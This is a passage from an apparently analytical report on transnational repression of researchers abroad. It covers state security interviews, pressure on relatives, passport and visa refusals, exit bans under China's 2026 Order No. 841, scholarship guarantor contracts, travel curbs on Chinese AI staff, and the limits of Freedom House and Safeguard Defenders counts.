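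Students who go home describe blunter conversations. Human Rights Watch's *They Don't Understand the Fear We Have* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 pro-democracy students at Australian universities (11 from mainland China and 13 from Hong Kong), 22 academics and two members of the official Chinese students' association. When Wang Li (a pseudonym) returned to China in 2020, Ministry of State Security officers questioned him for two hours. They wanted every detail of his time in Australia and the names of people he knew there. When he held back, they threatened to detain him for a long time.

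Adam, a Uyghur, went home briefly during his studies, and state security officers called him in three or four times over several months. They gave him a list and asked him to film the people who came to Uyghur events and to collect addresses and car registrations. They offered to pay for his degree and said agreeing would be good for his family.

Chinese courts have punished people for what they wrote as students abroad, which makes the threats credible. One court sentenced a University of Minnesota student to six months in prison for more than 40 tweets he posted while in the United States.

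Saudi Arabia has gone much further. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe how the authorities arrested a Saudi graduate student at Leeds University in England while she was visiting her family. In 2022 a court sentenced her to more than 30 years in prison for following and retweeting activists on Twitter. Her prosecution became public, but a researcher questioned over tea in China can return to her laboratory without anyone there knowing.

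### By phone or video

Officers who make contact this way can keep it up after the researcher has left. Adam transferred to a university in another Australian state, partly so he could tell the officers there were no Uyghurs there to report on. They added him on WeChat anyway and kept sending friendly messages asking how life was.

After Adam attended a demonstration in support of Hong Kong in 2019, police in Xinjiang called his mother to the station several times and had her ring him. On one call she asked for his passport details, home address and student ID. He made up an Australian law that forbade him from sharing them. An officer then took the phone from her, told him to stop talking nonsense and send the details, and asked whether he wasn't worried about his family.

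Adam rang the Australian Federal Police. He said they told him that if he was concerned, he should just not give the details. He didn't tell his university.

Iranian officials did much the same when they held a BBC Persian journalist's sister to force the journalist into an interrogation over Skype. Officers have less control over a video interview than over one at a police station, so they compensate by having a relative in the room or in a cell.

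Britain has produced newer evidence, though most of it is second-hand. In August 2025 the charity UK-China Transparency published "Cold Crisis", a study of Chinese studies at British universities based on 50 detailed survey responses from scholars in the field. Times Higher Education's *China’s campus repression being ‘partially replicated’ in UK* (2025) reports that respondents described harassment by visiting scholars and pressure from university administrators to avoid sensitive topics. It also reports that one respondent said Chinese students had described approaches by Chinese police, which is second-hand evidence of police contact.

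### Through parents and colleagues

The informal interviews that students report most often are with their relatives. Amnesty International's *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024) draws on interviews, held in late 2023, with 32 students and recent graduates at universities in eight countries of Western Europe and North America. Nineteen came from mainland China, 12 from Hong Kong and one from Macau. Ten of the 32 said that Chinese officials had approached their families about what they were doing abroad. Two more knew of close associates in the same country whose families had been approached.

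Most of these approaches were visits and phone calls from local police to the parents. In two cases police questioned relatives at a station for several hours, but they had not arrested a relative of any of the 32. Officers gave parents similar instructions. They told the father of a student called Rowan to teach her to love the country and not say negative things about it, and they told William's mother not to let unfriendly foreign forces use her son.

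Sometimes the officers deliberately showed how much they knew. When they visited Jack's parents, they had the ages, workplaces and Party membership of about 20 of his relatives, and warned that his activities would affect those relatives' political background checks. They showed Henry's parents transcripts of his WeChat chats with the family.

Police may also tell parents to keep quiet about the visit, so that the warning seems to come from the family. Jordan, a student in the United States, had a YouTube channel about political prisoners and had joined an online Tiananmen vigil. His parents asked him to write them a letter promising never to take part in political activities in the US again. He suspected the police were behind the request, because his parents could not see YouTube in China. Later his father held up a note during a video call to tell him that someone was monitoring it, and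 his parents eventually confirmed that officers had visited them.

This means that a count based on what students know will miss some cases, and that a student who receives an anxious call from home can't tell whether the anxiety is her parents' own. One of Amnesty's interviewees said this made him very anxious whenever his parents rang.

The Australian interviews contain fewer such cases, but these cases are better verified. Human Rights Watch confirmed three in which police had visited or asked to meet a student's family. One student, Li Wei, had run a Twitter account under a false name. In March 2020 police called his parents to a station, issued an official warning, and said he might face at least three years in prison if he came home. He deleted the account.

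The American evidence is similar. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, who spoke to about a dozen students, scholars and administrators, give an anonymised account of a campus protest where observers took photographs and video. Police in the students' home country later contacted relatives of the protesters and arrested some of them.

Officers can also put pressure on an academic's colleagues, and this has stopped research. Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University in England, led a project on the forced labour of Uyghurs. Chinese state security officers reportedly interrogated a member of the university's staff in Beijing, and a Chinese company named in one of the project's publications sued for defamation. The university ended the project and took Murphy's published work off its website, according to Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Government Threatens Academic Freedom in the UK* (2025).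 Documents reported in the BBC's *China intimidated UK university to ditch human rights research, documents show* show that it had already decided in late 2024 not to publish a final piece of research.

The lawsuit makes it hard to say how much the interrogation contributed. But the officers did not need any hold over Murphy herself, because her employer had someone in Beijing.

### What the interviews achieve

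The most common result is self-censorship. More than half of the academics whom Human Rights Watch interviewed in Australia said they regularly censored themselves when talking about China. In Amnesty's study, virtually all the students did so to some degree, and a third said fear had made them change the focus of their studies. Logan, a recent graduate of a European university, wanted to publish his thesis but chose not to.

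Established scholars adapt as well. Nearly half of the scholars in Greitens and Truex's survey had described a project in different words while in China. Almost a quarter had steered a project away from its most sensitive parts, and 15.5 per cent had abandoned one. One respondent wrote that with family in China there was really no choice.

Far more people changed their work than had ever spoken to an officer, so police interviews cannot have directly caused most of these changes. Two-thirds of the scholars thought their research was sensitive, yet 57 per cent reported no repressive experience. People act on what they hear has happened to others. Five of the 12 Hong Kong students in Amnesty's study mentioned the same woman, who was jailed for two months over social media posts she made as a student in Japan. Adamson and Tsourapas describe this form of control, which requires few interviews.

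Some of the caution has other explanations. Many of the scholars said they chose their words carefully to protect the Chinese people they had interviewed, which they regarded as ordinary research ethics. Only 20 per cent rated political pressure from China as very important to their research and publications, compared with 41 per cent for the demands of tenure and promotion. However, these scholars have careers outside the mainland, and most are not Chinese citizens.

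Officers also want reports on other people, but it is much harder to find out whether they get them. Wang Li's interviewers asked for names. Respondents to the British survey alleged that Chinese students had been pressured to spy on classmates, The Spectator Australia reports. In 2017 a student at an Australian university gave a class presentation on self-immolation in Tibet, and word of it reached her parents' superiors in China through one of their workplaces. Her lecturer concluded that somebody in the class of 80 or 90 had reported it, but never found out who. The report may not have come from an interview. Academics told Human Rights Watch that many students who complain about classes act out of patriotism, without anyone directing them.

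The suspicion harms students whether or not it is accurate. Nearly half of the students in Amnesty's study feared that other students might report them, and many therefore avoided their compatriots, the people most likely to understand their position. Times Higher Education's *Treat surveillance of Chinese students in UK as ‘welfare threat’* (2026) reports that a critic of censorship at University College London has called on universities to treat the monitoring of seminars as a danger to students' safety.

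### How common the practice is

Most of these studies can show that the practice exists, and in which countries, but not how often it happens. Amnesty's interviewees were not typical of Chinese students abroad. Many had gone to protests, and six saw no option but to apply for asylum. Extrapolating from them would mean that officials had approached the families of about 280,000 of the estimated 900,000 Chinese students abroad, and nobody claims that. Human Rights Watch chose its 24 students because they were pro-democracy, and says that most Chinese students in Australia either stay out of political disputes or express their views peacefully.

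The samples also leave out people who may have faced worse treatment. Many students declined to speak to Human Rights Watch for fear of the consequences, and Amnesty could not interview any international students from Tibet or Xinjiang.

The figure of 9 per cent is more reliable because it has a known denominator, but 71 per cent of the scholars contacted did not complete the survey. If the authorities had interviewed none of those people, the true share of all those contacted would be 2.6 per cent. The true share could be higher than 9 per cent if scholars who had been to tea were wary of answering questions about it.

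The survey is also old. Truex wrote in *Researching China in Hard Times* that its shelf life was cut short when Covid halted research in China in 2020. Conditions seem to have worsened since then. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to China has shrunk significantly. *Researching China from Japan* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2025) notes that since the 2010s scholars at Japanese institutions, whatever their nationality, have occasionally been detained or gone missing on the mainland.

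None of these studies was designed to measure what happens to natural scientists or engineers. The scholars in the 2018 survey usually attracted attention by doing fieldwork, such as asking for archives, giving talks or going to watch a protest. About 21 per cent of the anthropologists had had an interview, against fewer than 4 per cent of the economists, although both groups were small. A computer scientist who goes home to see her parents does none of those things, which suggests that her risk is lower. But the survey covered people whom officials noticed because of their research on China, and not those whom officials might seek out for what they already know.

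## Passports, visas, exit bans and scholarship contracts

The officers who threatened to stop a visiting scholar from leaving or entering the mainland could have carried out the threat, because governments issue passports, grant visas and run borders. Measures of this kind are called mobility controls. They include refusing, cancelling or confiscating passports, withholding consular services or visas, and banning people from leaving or entering a country. Officials can use them without visiting the person's parents.

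*No Way In or Out*, a Freedom House study by Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia (2024), is the widest survey of governments that restrict movement to punish, coerce or control people they regard as threats or political opponents. It found at least 55 such governments. At least 40 ban travel, 38 seize, cancel or refuse passports and similar documents, and 12 deny consular services. Some also strip critics of their citizenship, most often in the Middle East and North Africa.

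These figures are counts of governments, not people, so a state that has stopped one journalist at an airport is counted the same as one that has confiscated the passports of a whole region. The study's detail comes from interviews with 31 people from Belarus, India, Nicaragua, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, most of them dissidents, journalists and activists. It is therefore good evidence of how the controls work but weak evidence of how often they affect scientists.

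### When a passport runs out abroad

A foreign-national researcher usually needs a valid passport from her origin state to travel to conferences, and often to renew her right to live where she works. Interviewees without one had trouble opening bank accounts and renewing other papers. If the consulate will not renew her passport, she can go home to get a new one or stay and risk losing her legal status. The origin state does not need to know where she lives, because she eventually has to come to the consulate.

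In September 2023 a presidential decree forbade Belarusian consulates to renew anyone's passport, which affected about 300,000 Belarusians abroad, many of whom had fled the repression that followed the 2020 election. Some consulates had already been refusing or stalling. The embassy in Britain told Hanna, a writer and activist living there, that she could collect her new passport in Belarus if she had nothing to fear. Anastasiya, another Belarusian in Britain, never got a formal answer to her application, and consular staff warned her husband that he might lose his own connections to Belarus if she kept up her activism. Under the decree, even a physicist with no involvement in politics has to return to Belarus for a new passport, and the authorities can decide what to do with that person on arrival.

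Saudi Arabia has tried to get particular individuals to return. Khalid Aljabri, whose father was a senior official before breaking with the regime, was training and working in medicine abroad when consular officials told him that he would have to renew his passport in the kingdom. He called it a trap and did not go. Even after he became a permanent resident of Canada, he had difficulty travelling for work. Abdullah Alaoudh, the son of a detained cleric, received a one-way ticket from the embassy overnight. He said that getting a ticket had taken months when he was a Saudi-sponsored scholar. Chinese officials similarly refused to renew the passports of Uyghurs in Turkey but offered them documents for a one-way trip to China.

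A government can also cancel a passport before it expires. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey dismissed thousands of academics by emergency decree and cancelled their passports, so those in the country could not take up posts abroad. Three academics who had signed a petition for an end to the fighting in the Kurdish south-east took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. Slipowitz and colleagues report that the court found in March 2023, more than six years after the coup attempt, that Turkey had violated the three academics' rights.

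People sometimes end up without a valid passport because of a quarrel between governments. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the authorities withdrew diplomats from several countries that had criticised the vote, so some Venezuelans living there had nowhere to renew their passports, according to Freedom House. The authorities also cancelled the passports of activists and journalists.

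### When a visa is refused

A researcher who becomes a citizen of the host state no longer needs the origin state's passport, but she still needs its permission to visit. In February 2024 Nitasha Kaul, a British-Indian professor at the University of Westminster, flew to Bangalore for a conference on the Indian constitution at the invitation of the state government. Although she had the right documents, officials held her under armed guard for 24 hours and deported her. Months later she received a letter accusing her of "anti-India activities" without citing any article or speech. It gave her 15 days to explain why she should keep her status as an overseas citizen of India, which lets people of Indian origin enter without a visa. Her elderly, ill mother lives in India.

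Between 2014 and May 2023 the Indian authorities withdrew that status from at least 102 people. That is a small number compared with the millions who hold it, but others notice each case. Ria Chakrabarty of the campaign group Hindus for Human Rights said that academics whose work is similar to Kaul's now wonder whether they should be less prominent.

China does not recognise dual nationality. A Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily becomes a citizen of another country automatically loses Chinese nationality, as Song and Guan (2026) explain in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, written for clients of the Chinese law firm Han Kun. After that, she enters China as a foreigner, with a visa or under a visa-free scheme. Some people keep using their old Chinese identity card or passport because it is convenient for banking and travel. Song and Guan warn that the authorities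 can now compare passport use, travel history and household registration across databases, and that people who keep these documents risk confiscation, penalties or trouble at the border. The old documents might also give an officer a reason to question a visiting engineer.

Giving up visits home does the least damage to a career of the four choices that mobility controls force on people abroad, because the researcher keeps her job and her legal status. How much the loss matters depends on who is at home, and for someone with an ailing parent it may matter more than the job. Officials can also offer visits home as an inducement, as the officer who tried to recruit Sulaiman Gu did.

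### When the border closes behind a visitor

An exit ban stops a person from leaving a country. In China it can apply to someone under no other restriction, who may learn of it only at the airport. Safeguard Defenders published the main study of the subject, *Trapped*, in the spring of 2023. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, the study identified at least 14 Chinese laws that provide for exit bans. In an update, Safeguard Defenders noted that an amended counter-espionage law, which came into force that July, brought the total to at least 15. The amended law allows bans on anyone the authorities suspect of espionage, Chinese or foreign, and on Chinese nationals they believe may harm national security after leaving.

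The number of laws shows how many agencies can impose exit bans, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so for political ends. Chinese courts also ban people from leaving over unpaid debts and business disputes. Safeguard Defenders focuses on a narrower group, including human rights lawyers, their families and outspoken scholars. Its update mentions bans on teenagers and people in their eighties.

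A foreign passport doesn't rule out an exit ban. In July 2025 it emerged that Chinese authorities were preventing a US Commerce Department employee and a Wells Fargo banker from leaving the country. The Commerce Department employee had gone to see family and, according to press reports, had not declared his government job on his visa application. China's foreign ministry said the banker was involved in a criminal case. Human Rights Watch points out that neither faced a criminal charge. These are two cases among a very large number of visits, and neither person was a scientist, but naturalised researchers often make family visits like the Commerce Department employee's.

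Other governments often leave no record of the ban. In Saudi Arabia bans used to be official, but since 2017 people have found out about them at the airport. Indian officials stopped the Kashmiri photojournalist Sanna Irshad Mattoo from flying to the United States in October 2022 to receive a Pulitzer Prize. Another Kashmiri journalist went to one government office after another to ask what the problem was, and nobody could say. Rumours of such bans also affect people who are not on any list. A Kashmiri academic told Slipowitz and colleagues that some Indian students abroad did not know whether they could safely travel even within Europe.

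The researcher therefore has to choose between missing the visit and taking a risk that neither she nor her employer can measure, because they have no register to check before she books a flight. If officers stop her from leaving, they can take as long as they like. She can stay with her parents and answer her phone, so colleagues abroad may believe she has extended her leave.

### When a relative cannot leave

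Officials can also ban relatives from leaving because of what someone abroad has done. Alaoudh left Saudi Arabia, but 19 members of his family are under unofficial travel bans. Sometime between December 2017 and February 2018, the Saudi authorities also imposed a travel ban on the family of Loujain al-Hathloul, a women's rights activist. Nicaragua's government gives bus companies and airlines the names of people who may not cross the border. Félix Maradiaga, an exiled opposition figure, said his brother in the United States cannot go back to see his own children, and that the children cannot leave because of their surname.

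Chinese police made Xie Fang's ban conditional on her husband's return, so he had to decide whether to go back. Alaoudh's relatives have had no explanation for their bans, so he has no demand to meet or refuse. A ban without a condition can punish him and frighten other Saudis abroad, but it can't be used to make him do anything in particular until someone sets a condition.

An exit ban would change little for many families, since the parents had no plans to travel. It matters to a spouse or child who was due to join the researcher, or to parents who expected to visit their grandchildren abroad.

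### What China's 2026 provisions add

In July 2026 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, signed State Council Order No. 841, a set of 19 articles on leaving and entering the country. It took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation of the first seven articles, gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

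| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Illegal or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
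| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

The government could already stop citizens from leaving the country before 2026. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments stop any citizen whose departure might endanger national security or interests. Order No. 841 names conduct that can lead to a ban, and two of the grounds are relevant to researchers.

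Exit bans for illegal activity abroad affect Chinese citizens who live overseas and come home to visit. The ban starts on the day they return, and embassies have a formal role in establishing what they did abroad. The order does not define illegal activity. It may include conduct that is legal where it took place, since China has already jailed a student for tweets he posted in Minnesota.

The technology ground affects people who know something that China wants to keep. Song and Guan list AI research and development staff among those who should pay particular attention. They advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to review cases where an employee leaves for an overseas competitor. A Chinese engineer who left a Shenzhen company for a lab in California could face questions about the move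 when visiting China years later.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about whom the technology ground covers. Song and Guan say that it applies only to someone who has broken a relevant rule, and that the authorities may not ban people for their occupation or employer alone, so a job at an American AI lab would not be enough. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre, reads the same article more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security might be at risk, whether or not the person has broken a specific rule. The wording of the technology ground supports Song and Guan, since it begins with a violation. But the older Article 12(5) requires no violation and remains in force, so the narrower reading protects researchers less than it seems to.

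Under the new rules, the authority that imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons and how to appeal. Song and Guan think this makes the system more predictable. The authority may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that Human Rights Watch says violates due process. The cases that matter most to researchers are the most likely to fall under this exception. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* reports that the government had issued no implementing rules when the order took effect.

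Naturalised researchers fall under the rules for foreigners. According to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a false statement on a visa application can now lead to an entry ban of one to five years, whereas the usual result used to be a refusal. The authorities can also refuse visas and entry to people on China's sanctions lists. Human Rights Watch says the order also lets them bar listed foreigners from leaving, but the article it cites covers only the refusal of documents and entry. Other laws govern foreigners' exit, including the counter-espionage law and a rule that stops criminal suspects and defendants from leaving.

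The Chinese government says these measures are lawful and aimed at few people. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists the regulation's aims as orderly administration, the protection of travellers' rights, and national sovereignty, security and development. Officials said the technology ground is meant to prevent the illegal transfer of technology abroad. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the country's internet regulator said in September that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. International law allows a state to restrict departure for national security if the restriction is set out in law, necessary and proportionate. Human Rights Watch objects that terms as vague as "national security or interests" cannot meet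 that test, an objection that a basis in Chinese law would not answer.

### Scholarships with guarantors

A scholarship can tie a student to the origin state before she leaves. The China Scholarship Council, a body under the education ministry, pays for tens of thousands of Chinese students and researchers at foreign universities. Its contracts, which Swedish and German journalists reported on in early 2023, require scholarship holders to return to China when they finish and work there for two years. They must also report regularly to the Chinese embassy or consulate and must not harm the country's interests. If they break the contract, they must repay the money plus a 30 per cent penalty. Two guarantors in China also sign and share the debt. The contracts that the German reporters examined barred guarantors from leaving China for more than three months during the scholarship.

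Some terms of these scholarship contracts are ordinary. Many governments expect the students they sponsor to come home, and the United States requires some exchange visitors to spend two years in their own country before they can settle in the US. Progress reports are also normal, although sending them to a diplomatic mission is less usual. The unusual terms are the political promise and the requirement for guarantors, who are often relatives and who owe money if the student stays away. An officer does not have to make threats, because the student already knows what her guarantors would owe. The published terms are evidence of pressure to return and keep quiet, but not of recruitment, since they do not ask for a laboratory's results.

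Several Swedish universities responded by pausing or ending their agreements with the council. In June 2023 the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany stopped taking researchers whose only funding came from it, partly because it thought the contracts kept them from using their academic freedom. Other German universities still accept these researchers.

American universities have acted mainly because of pressure over security. In August 2020 the University of North Texas ended the visits of 15 council-funded researchers, citing briefings from law enforcement. In July 2025 the chairman of the House select committee on China wrote to seven universities questioning their partnerships with the council. Dartmouth said it had already decided to leave the programme, and Notre Dame said it had begun to leave.

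Ending a partnership keeps new contracts out of a university, but it doesn't help students who have already signed, whose guarantors are still liable. It also shuts out applicants who have no other way to pay. Replacing the funding would remove the contract's hold on the student, but the university would have to pay for it.

In 2018, Saudi Arabia used scholarships against students who had done nothing to provoke it. That August, after Canada's foreign ministry publicly called for the release of imprisoned Saudi activists, Riyadh expelled the Canadian ambassador and told thousands of state-funded students to leave Canada within weeks. They included doctors in training on whom Canadian hospitals relied, and the Saudi government later let these doctors stay until they found places elsewhere. The government withdrew the students' funding, without which most could not stay, and did not threaten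 their relatives.

### Controls on AI staff inside China

China has long held the passports of senior officials and managers of state companies, and has extended the practice to lower-level staff at schools, universities and hospitals. Since 2025 it has done the same with AI researchers at private firms. DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports that March, soon after the company's R1 model had shown how far Chinese labs had come with limited computing power. The Next Web reports that the formal reason was their possible access to state or commercial secrets, and that it was often unclear whether the employer or the government had given the instruction. Around the same time the authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

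In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Before that, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the version of the story in The Straits Times. Those affected included founders, researchers and executives, whom officials chose for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company commented. The number of people covered is unknown.

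InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays another Bloomberg report that by September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's permission to leave the country, even for short trips. Unlike the dissidents whose relatives face exit bans, these executives are in China and nobody has accused them of anything. But a family that stays behind gives a travelling executive a reason to come back.

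Other rules treat the movement of skilled people as a kind of export. Investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging overseas training when these involve technology that China bars from export. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes these rules and concludes that Beijing now governs elite scientists and engineers as it governs other strategic assets. The evidence supports that conclusion for people who work in China or whose technology began there.

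The case that comes closest to a foreign lab is Manus, which makes AI agents. The company started in China and moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the commission ordered the parties to undo the deal.

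The ban appears to have lasted until the companies were ready to comply. In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* relayed a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift it once the sale was undone, and that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon. On 1 September, Manus said it was independent again under its founding team. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* quotes Chinese ministries as saying the decision on the deal followed laws and regulations. It is not publicly known whether officials meant the travel ban as leverage, but lifting it reportedly depended on the sale being undone, as they wanted.

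When they were summoned, Xiao and Ji were running a business that an American company had bought, and living in Singapore did not protect them once they had flown to Beijing. But they had also founded that business, which had Chinese roots and was in a regulatory dispute over its sale. An ordinary Chinese researcher at Google or OpenAI has no deal for Beijing to block, and probably took no controlled technology out of China. None of these reports is about such a researcher, and none describes officials asking anyone for a foreign lab's secrets. In each case the aim was to keep knowledge in China, which a government can want without trying to get knowledge from people abroad.

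The controls may still affect researchers abroad, because those who go back may not be able to leave again. *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, in Information Age, reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said China had done very well at bringing talent home, but that these "might be one way journeys". On keeping people, Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). A Chinese researcher at a foreign lab who gets a job offer from a company in Hangzhou now has to consider that the company may ask for her passport.

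## What the FBI, Freedom House and Safeguard Defenders have counted

No organisation publishes how often a researcher's trip to take up a job offer or visit her parents leads to coercion. Freedom House and Safeguard Defenders publish large totals on transnational repression, while FBI officials have described the tactics without giving a total. Freedom House records physical attacks, detentions and deportations by any government. Safeguard Defenders works mainly from what Chinese agencies publish about their own operations abroad.

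### Freedom House: physical incidents

Freedom House has recorded 1,375 incidents in 107 host countries between 2014 and 2025, and attributes them to 54 governments. It finds them in press coverage, reports by civil society groups and international organisations, and other public material, according to its *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*. The count covers assassinations, assaults, detentions, unlawful deportations, unexplained disappearances and renditions, in which one state hands a person over to another state outside the normal legal process.

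The Congressional Research Service lists the totals by government, with China first at 319 incidents (23 per cent), followed by Turkey (160), Russia (100) and Tajikistan (94). The top ten governments account for more than 70 per cent of incidents. Saudi Arabia is not among them, although it has banned 19 relatives of one exile from travelling. The ranking shows which governments most often attack or seize people abroad, so a government that prefers to put pressure on their families can rank low.

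*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) counts 126 incidents in 2025, of which 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations. In February of that year, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China. If the database has one entry per person, as the totals suggest, that one decision produced almost a third of the year's incidents. Changes from year to year may therefore reflect a few group deportations more than any change in how governments behave.

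Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan also have to decide when a foreign government was responsible for an incident. They usually leave out immigration detention that does not end in deportation, unless there is evidence that a foreign government asked for it. Their latest update added six incidents in the United States but excluded people whose fate after deportation they could not establish, so the database probably omits the dozens of asylum seekers whom the United States flew back to Iran. This caution makes each entry more reliable but lowers the total.

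Most of the incidents happen far from the universities and companies that employ most foreign-national researchers in the West. In 2025, 69 of the 126 incidents took place in South-East Asia and East Africa, where neighbouring governments helped one another, and only 24 in Europe and the Americas. Thailand is the host country with the most incidents overall. A government that can ask Thai police to detain someone can't easily do the same in California, so it has more reason to threaten people there from a distance.

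The database leaves out those threats. The Congressional Research Service notes that they are hard to quantify and that Freedom House does not tally them case by case. Freedom House's definition of a physical incident excludes the visit to Zhihao Kong's parents and a call from a police station in Xinjiang to a student in Australia. Youlin Chen's arrest was physical, but it happened at Beijing airport, and the database records incidents in host countries. The best-known count of transnational repression therefore omits most of what a researcher abroad is likely to face.

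Freedom House says the recorded incidents are probably "only a small fraction" of all cases. Nobody knows what fraction, so the recorded total cannot be used to estimate how many cases there are.

### Safeguard Defenders: returns to China

Chinese agencies usually hide their pressure on dissidents, but they advertise their success in bringing back fugitives. Safeguard Defenders has used this publicity to produce several figures, which readers can easily confuse:

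| Figure | What it counts | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| 12,292 | Alleged fugitives whom the Party's anti-corruption agency says it recovered from abroad | 2014–2023 |
| 230,000 | People whom Chinese authorities persuaded to return in a campaign against telecom fraud | April 2021–July 2022 |
| 283 | Individual returns that Party and state sources describe | Mostly since 2014 |
| 102 | Police service stations abroad, in 53 countries | December 2022 |
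| 1,247 | Associations and other contacts abroad that Chinese bodies have designated as liaison points, in at least 91 countries | November 2026 |

The first figure comes from the yearly results of Operation Fox Hunt and Operation Sky Net, a broader campaign that absorbed Fox Hunt in 2015. Harth (2023) told a US congressional commission that "well over ten thousand" people had been returned up to October 2022. A year later, ICIJ's *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate* gave the total to the end of 2023 as 12,292. Both are running totals of the same returns, so adding them together would count people twice.

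The Party agency calls these cases "successful apprehensions", while Safeguard Defenders calls them forced returns. According to ICIJ, Chinese government data show that officials "persuaded" most of the alleged fugitives who returned between 2015 and 2018. Safeguard Defenders says this persuasion includes threats to punish relatives. The Party agency does not publish a file on each person, so outsiders cannot check how much force officials used in any case or whether the person was guilty. Harth and Chen say they cannot vouch for the accusations and do not mean to imply that everyone on the list is innocent. They also say the Party uses corruption charges against political rivals.

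The figure of 230,000 is almost 19 times as large and covers 16 months instead of ten years. It comes from a separate campaign against the gangs, many of them in South-East Asia, that defraud people in China by telephone and online. Most of these people were fraud suspects, not dissidents or scientists. But police could suspect people on very weak grounds. They put the woman who ran a restaurant in Phnom Penh on a list of suspects because she lived in Cambodia. The total doesn't distinguish someone who went home after one telephone call from someone whose mother was about to lose her electricity.

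This number is good evidence that local police across China can find and pressure large numbers of relatives of people abroad. We can infer very little from it about the risk to an engineer in London, whom an anti-fraud campaign would have had no reason to list.

Harth and Chen spent a year searching Party and state sources and found 283 accounts of individual returns, about 2 per cent of the official total, from at least 56 countries as well as Hong Kong and Macao. Some of the material is close to fiction. One source is a book by Lu Zheng, a police officer who joined the Fox Hunt team in 2014 to write about it. In a story that Harth and Chen adapt from such propaganda, a young officer meets a loan-fraud suspect at the Chinese consulate in Vancouver. The suspect tells her that he has Canadian citizenship and will be hard to extradite. She warns him that her colleagues may be less gentle next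 time, and two days later he is at the airport.

The dialogue may be invented, but it seems unlikely that a police author would invent a threat on Canadian soil if his superiors thought it embarrassing. Official accounts like this are strong evidence of what Chinese police consider acceptable, but weak evidence of who gets targeted, because the police choose which stories to tell. Harth and Chen observe that the Party publicises its pursuit of allegedly corrupt people to frighten others, and says much less about operations against prominent dissidents or minorities. Their separate list, drawn from the press and human rights groups, leans toward dissidents and minorities, since critics are more likely to tell their stories to journalists.

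### From police stations to liaison points

In September 2022 Safeguard Defenders reported that local Chinese police forces had opened service stations abroad. Its follow-up, *Patrol and Persuade* (2022), raised the number to at least 102 stations in 53 countries. The follow-up again relied on statements by Chinese authorities, police and state media, with help from journalists in the countries concerned. By December 2022, police in at least 12 countries had opened investigations.

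The number of stations does not measure how many people were threatened. Harth told the commission that her organisation could link at least three of the stations, in Spain, Serbia and France, to operations to persuade someone to return. The others may have done the same without publicising it, or done little besides renewing driving licences.

In November 2026 Safeguard Defenders published a much larger count in *A Formula for Repression*, a 156-page report by Harth with Yen-ting Chen and Anson Kwong. Introvigne (2026) describes its argument in detail in *How the CCP Is Exporting Its Anti-Cult Surveillance Grid to 91 Countries*. Chinese cities, towns and villages are divided into "grids" of about 1,000 people, each with a worker who keeps files on people and organisations, looks for "unstable factors" and settles disputes before they reach higher officials. *A Formula for Repression* argues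 that Party and state bodies are now extending this system abroad through Chinese associations. Radio Free Asia quotes an official text that describes large overseas associations as the model's backbone, and association leaders, Party members and police liaison officers as its nodes.

A liaison point is usually an existing body, such as a chamber of commerce or hometown association, that a Chinese agency has named as its contact. Head Topics' *人権NGOが中国の海外連絡拠点91カ国1247カ所を報告*, which summarises a report in the Japanese newspaper Sankei, lists their ordinary work as attracting investment, recruiting talent, helping with driving licences, giving legal advice and mediating civil disputes. Safeguard Defenders also found that some liaison points had gathered information on residents, obstructed protests or pressed suspects to go home.

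Headlines about 1,250 police stations are therefore misleading. According to UA.News' *Rights group reports 1,247 Chinese contact points in at least 91 countries*, Harth prefers the term "networked system", and 74 Chinese authorities take part. Only some are police forces. The others include prosecutors and courts, which the 2022 investigation did not cover.

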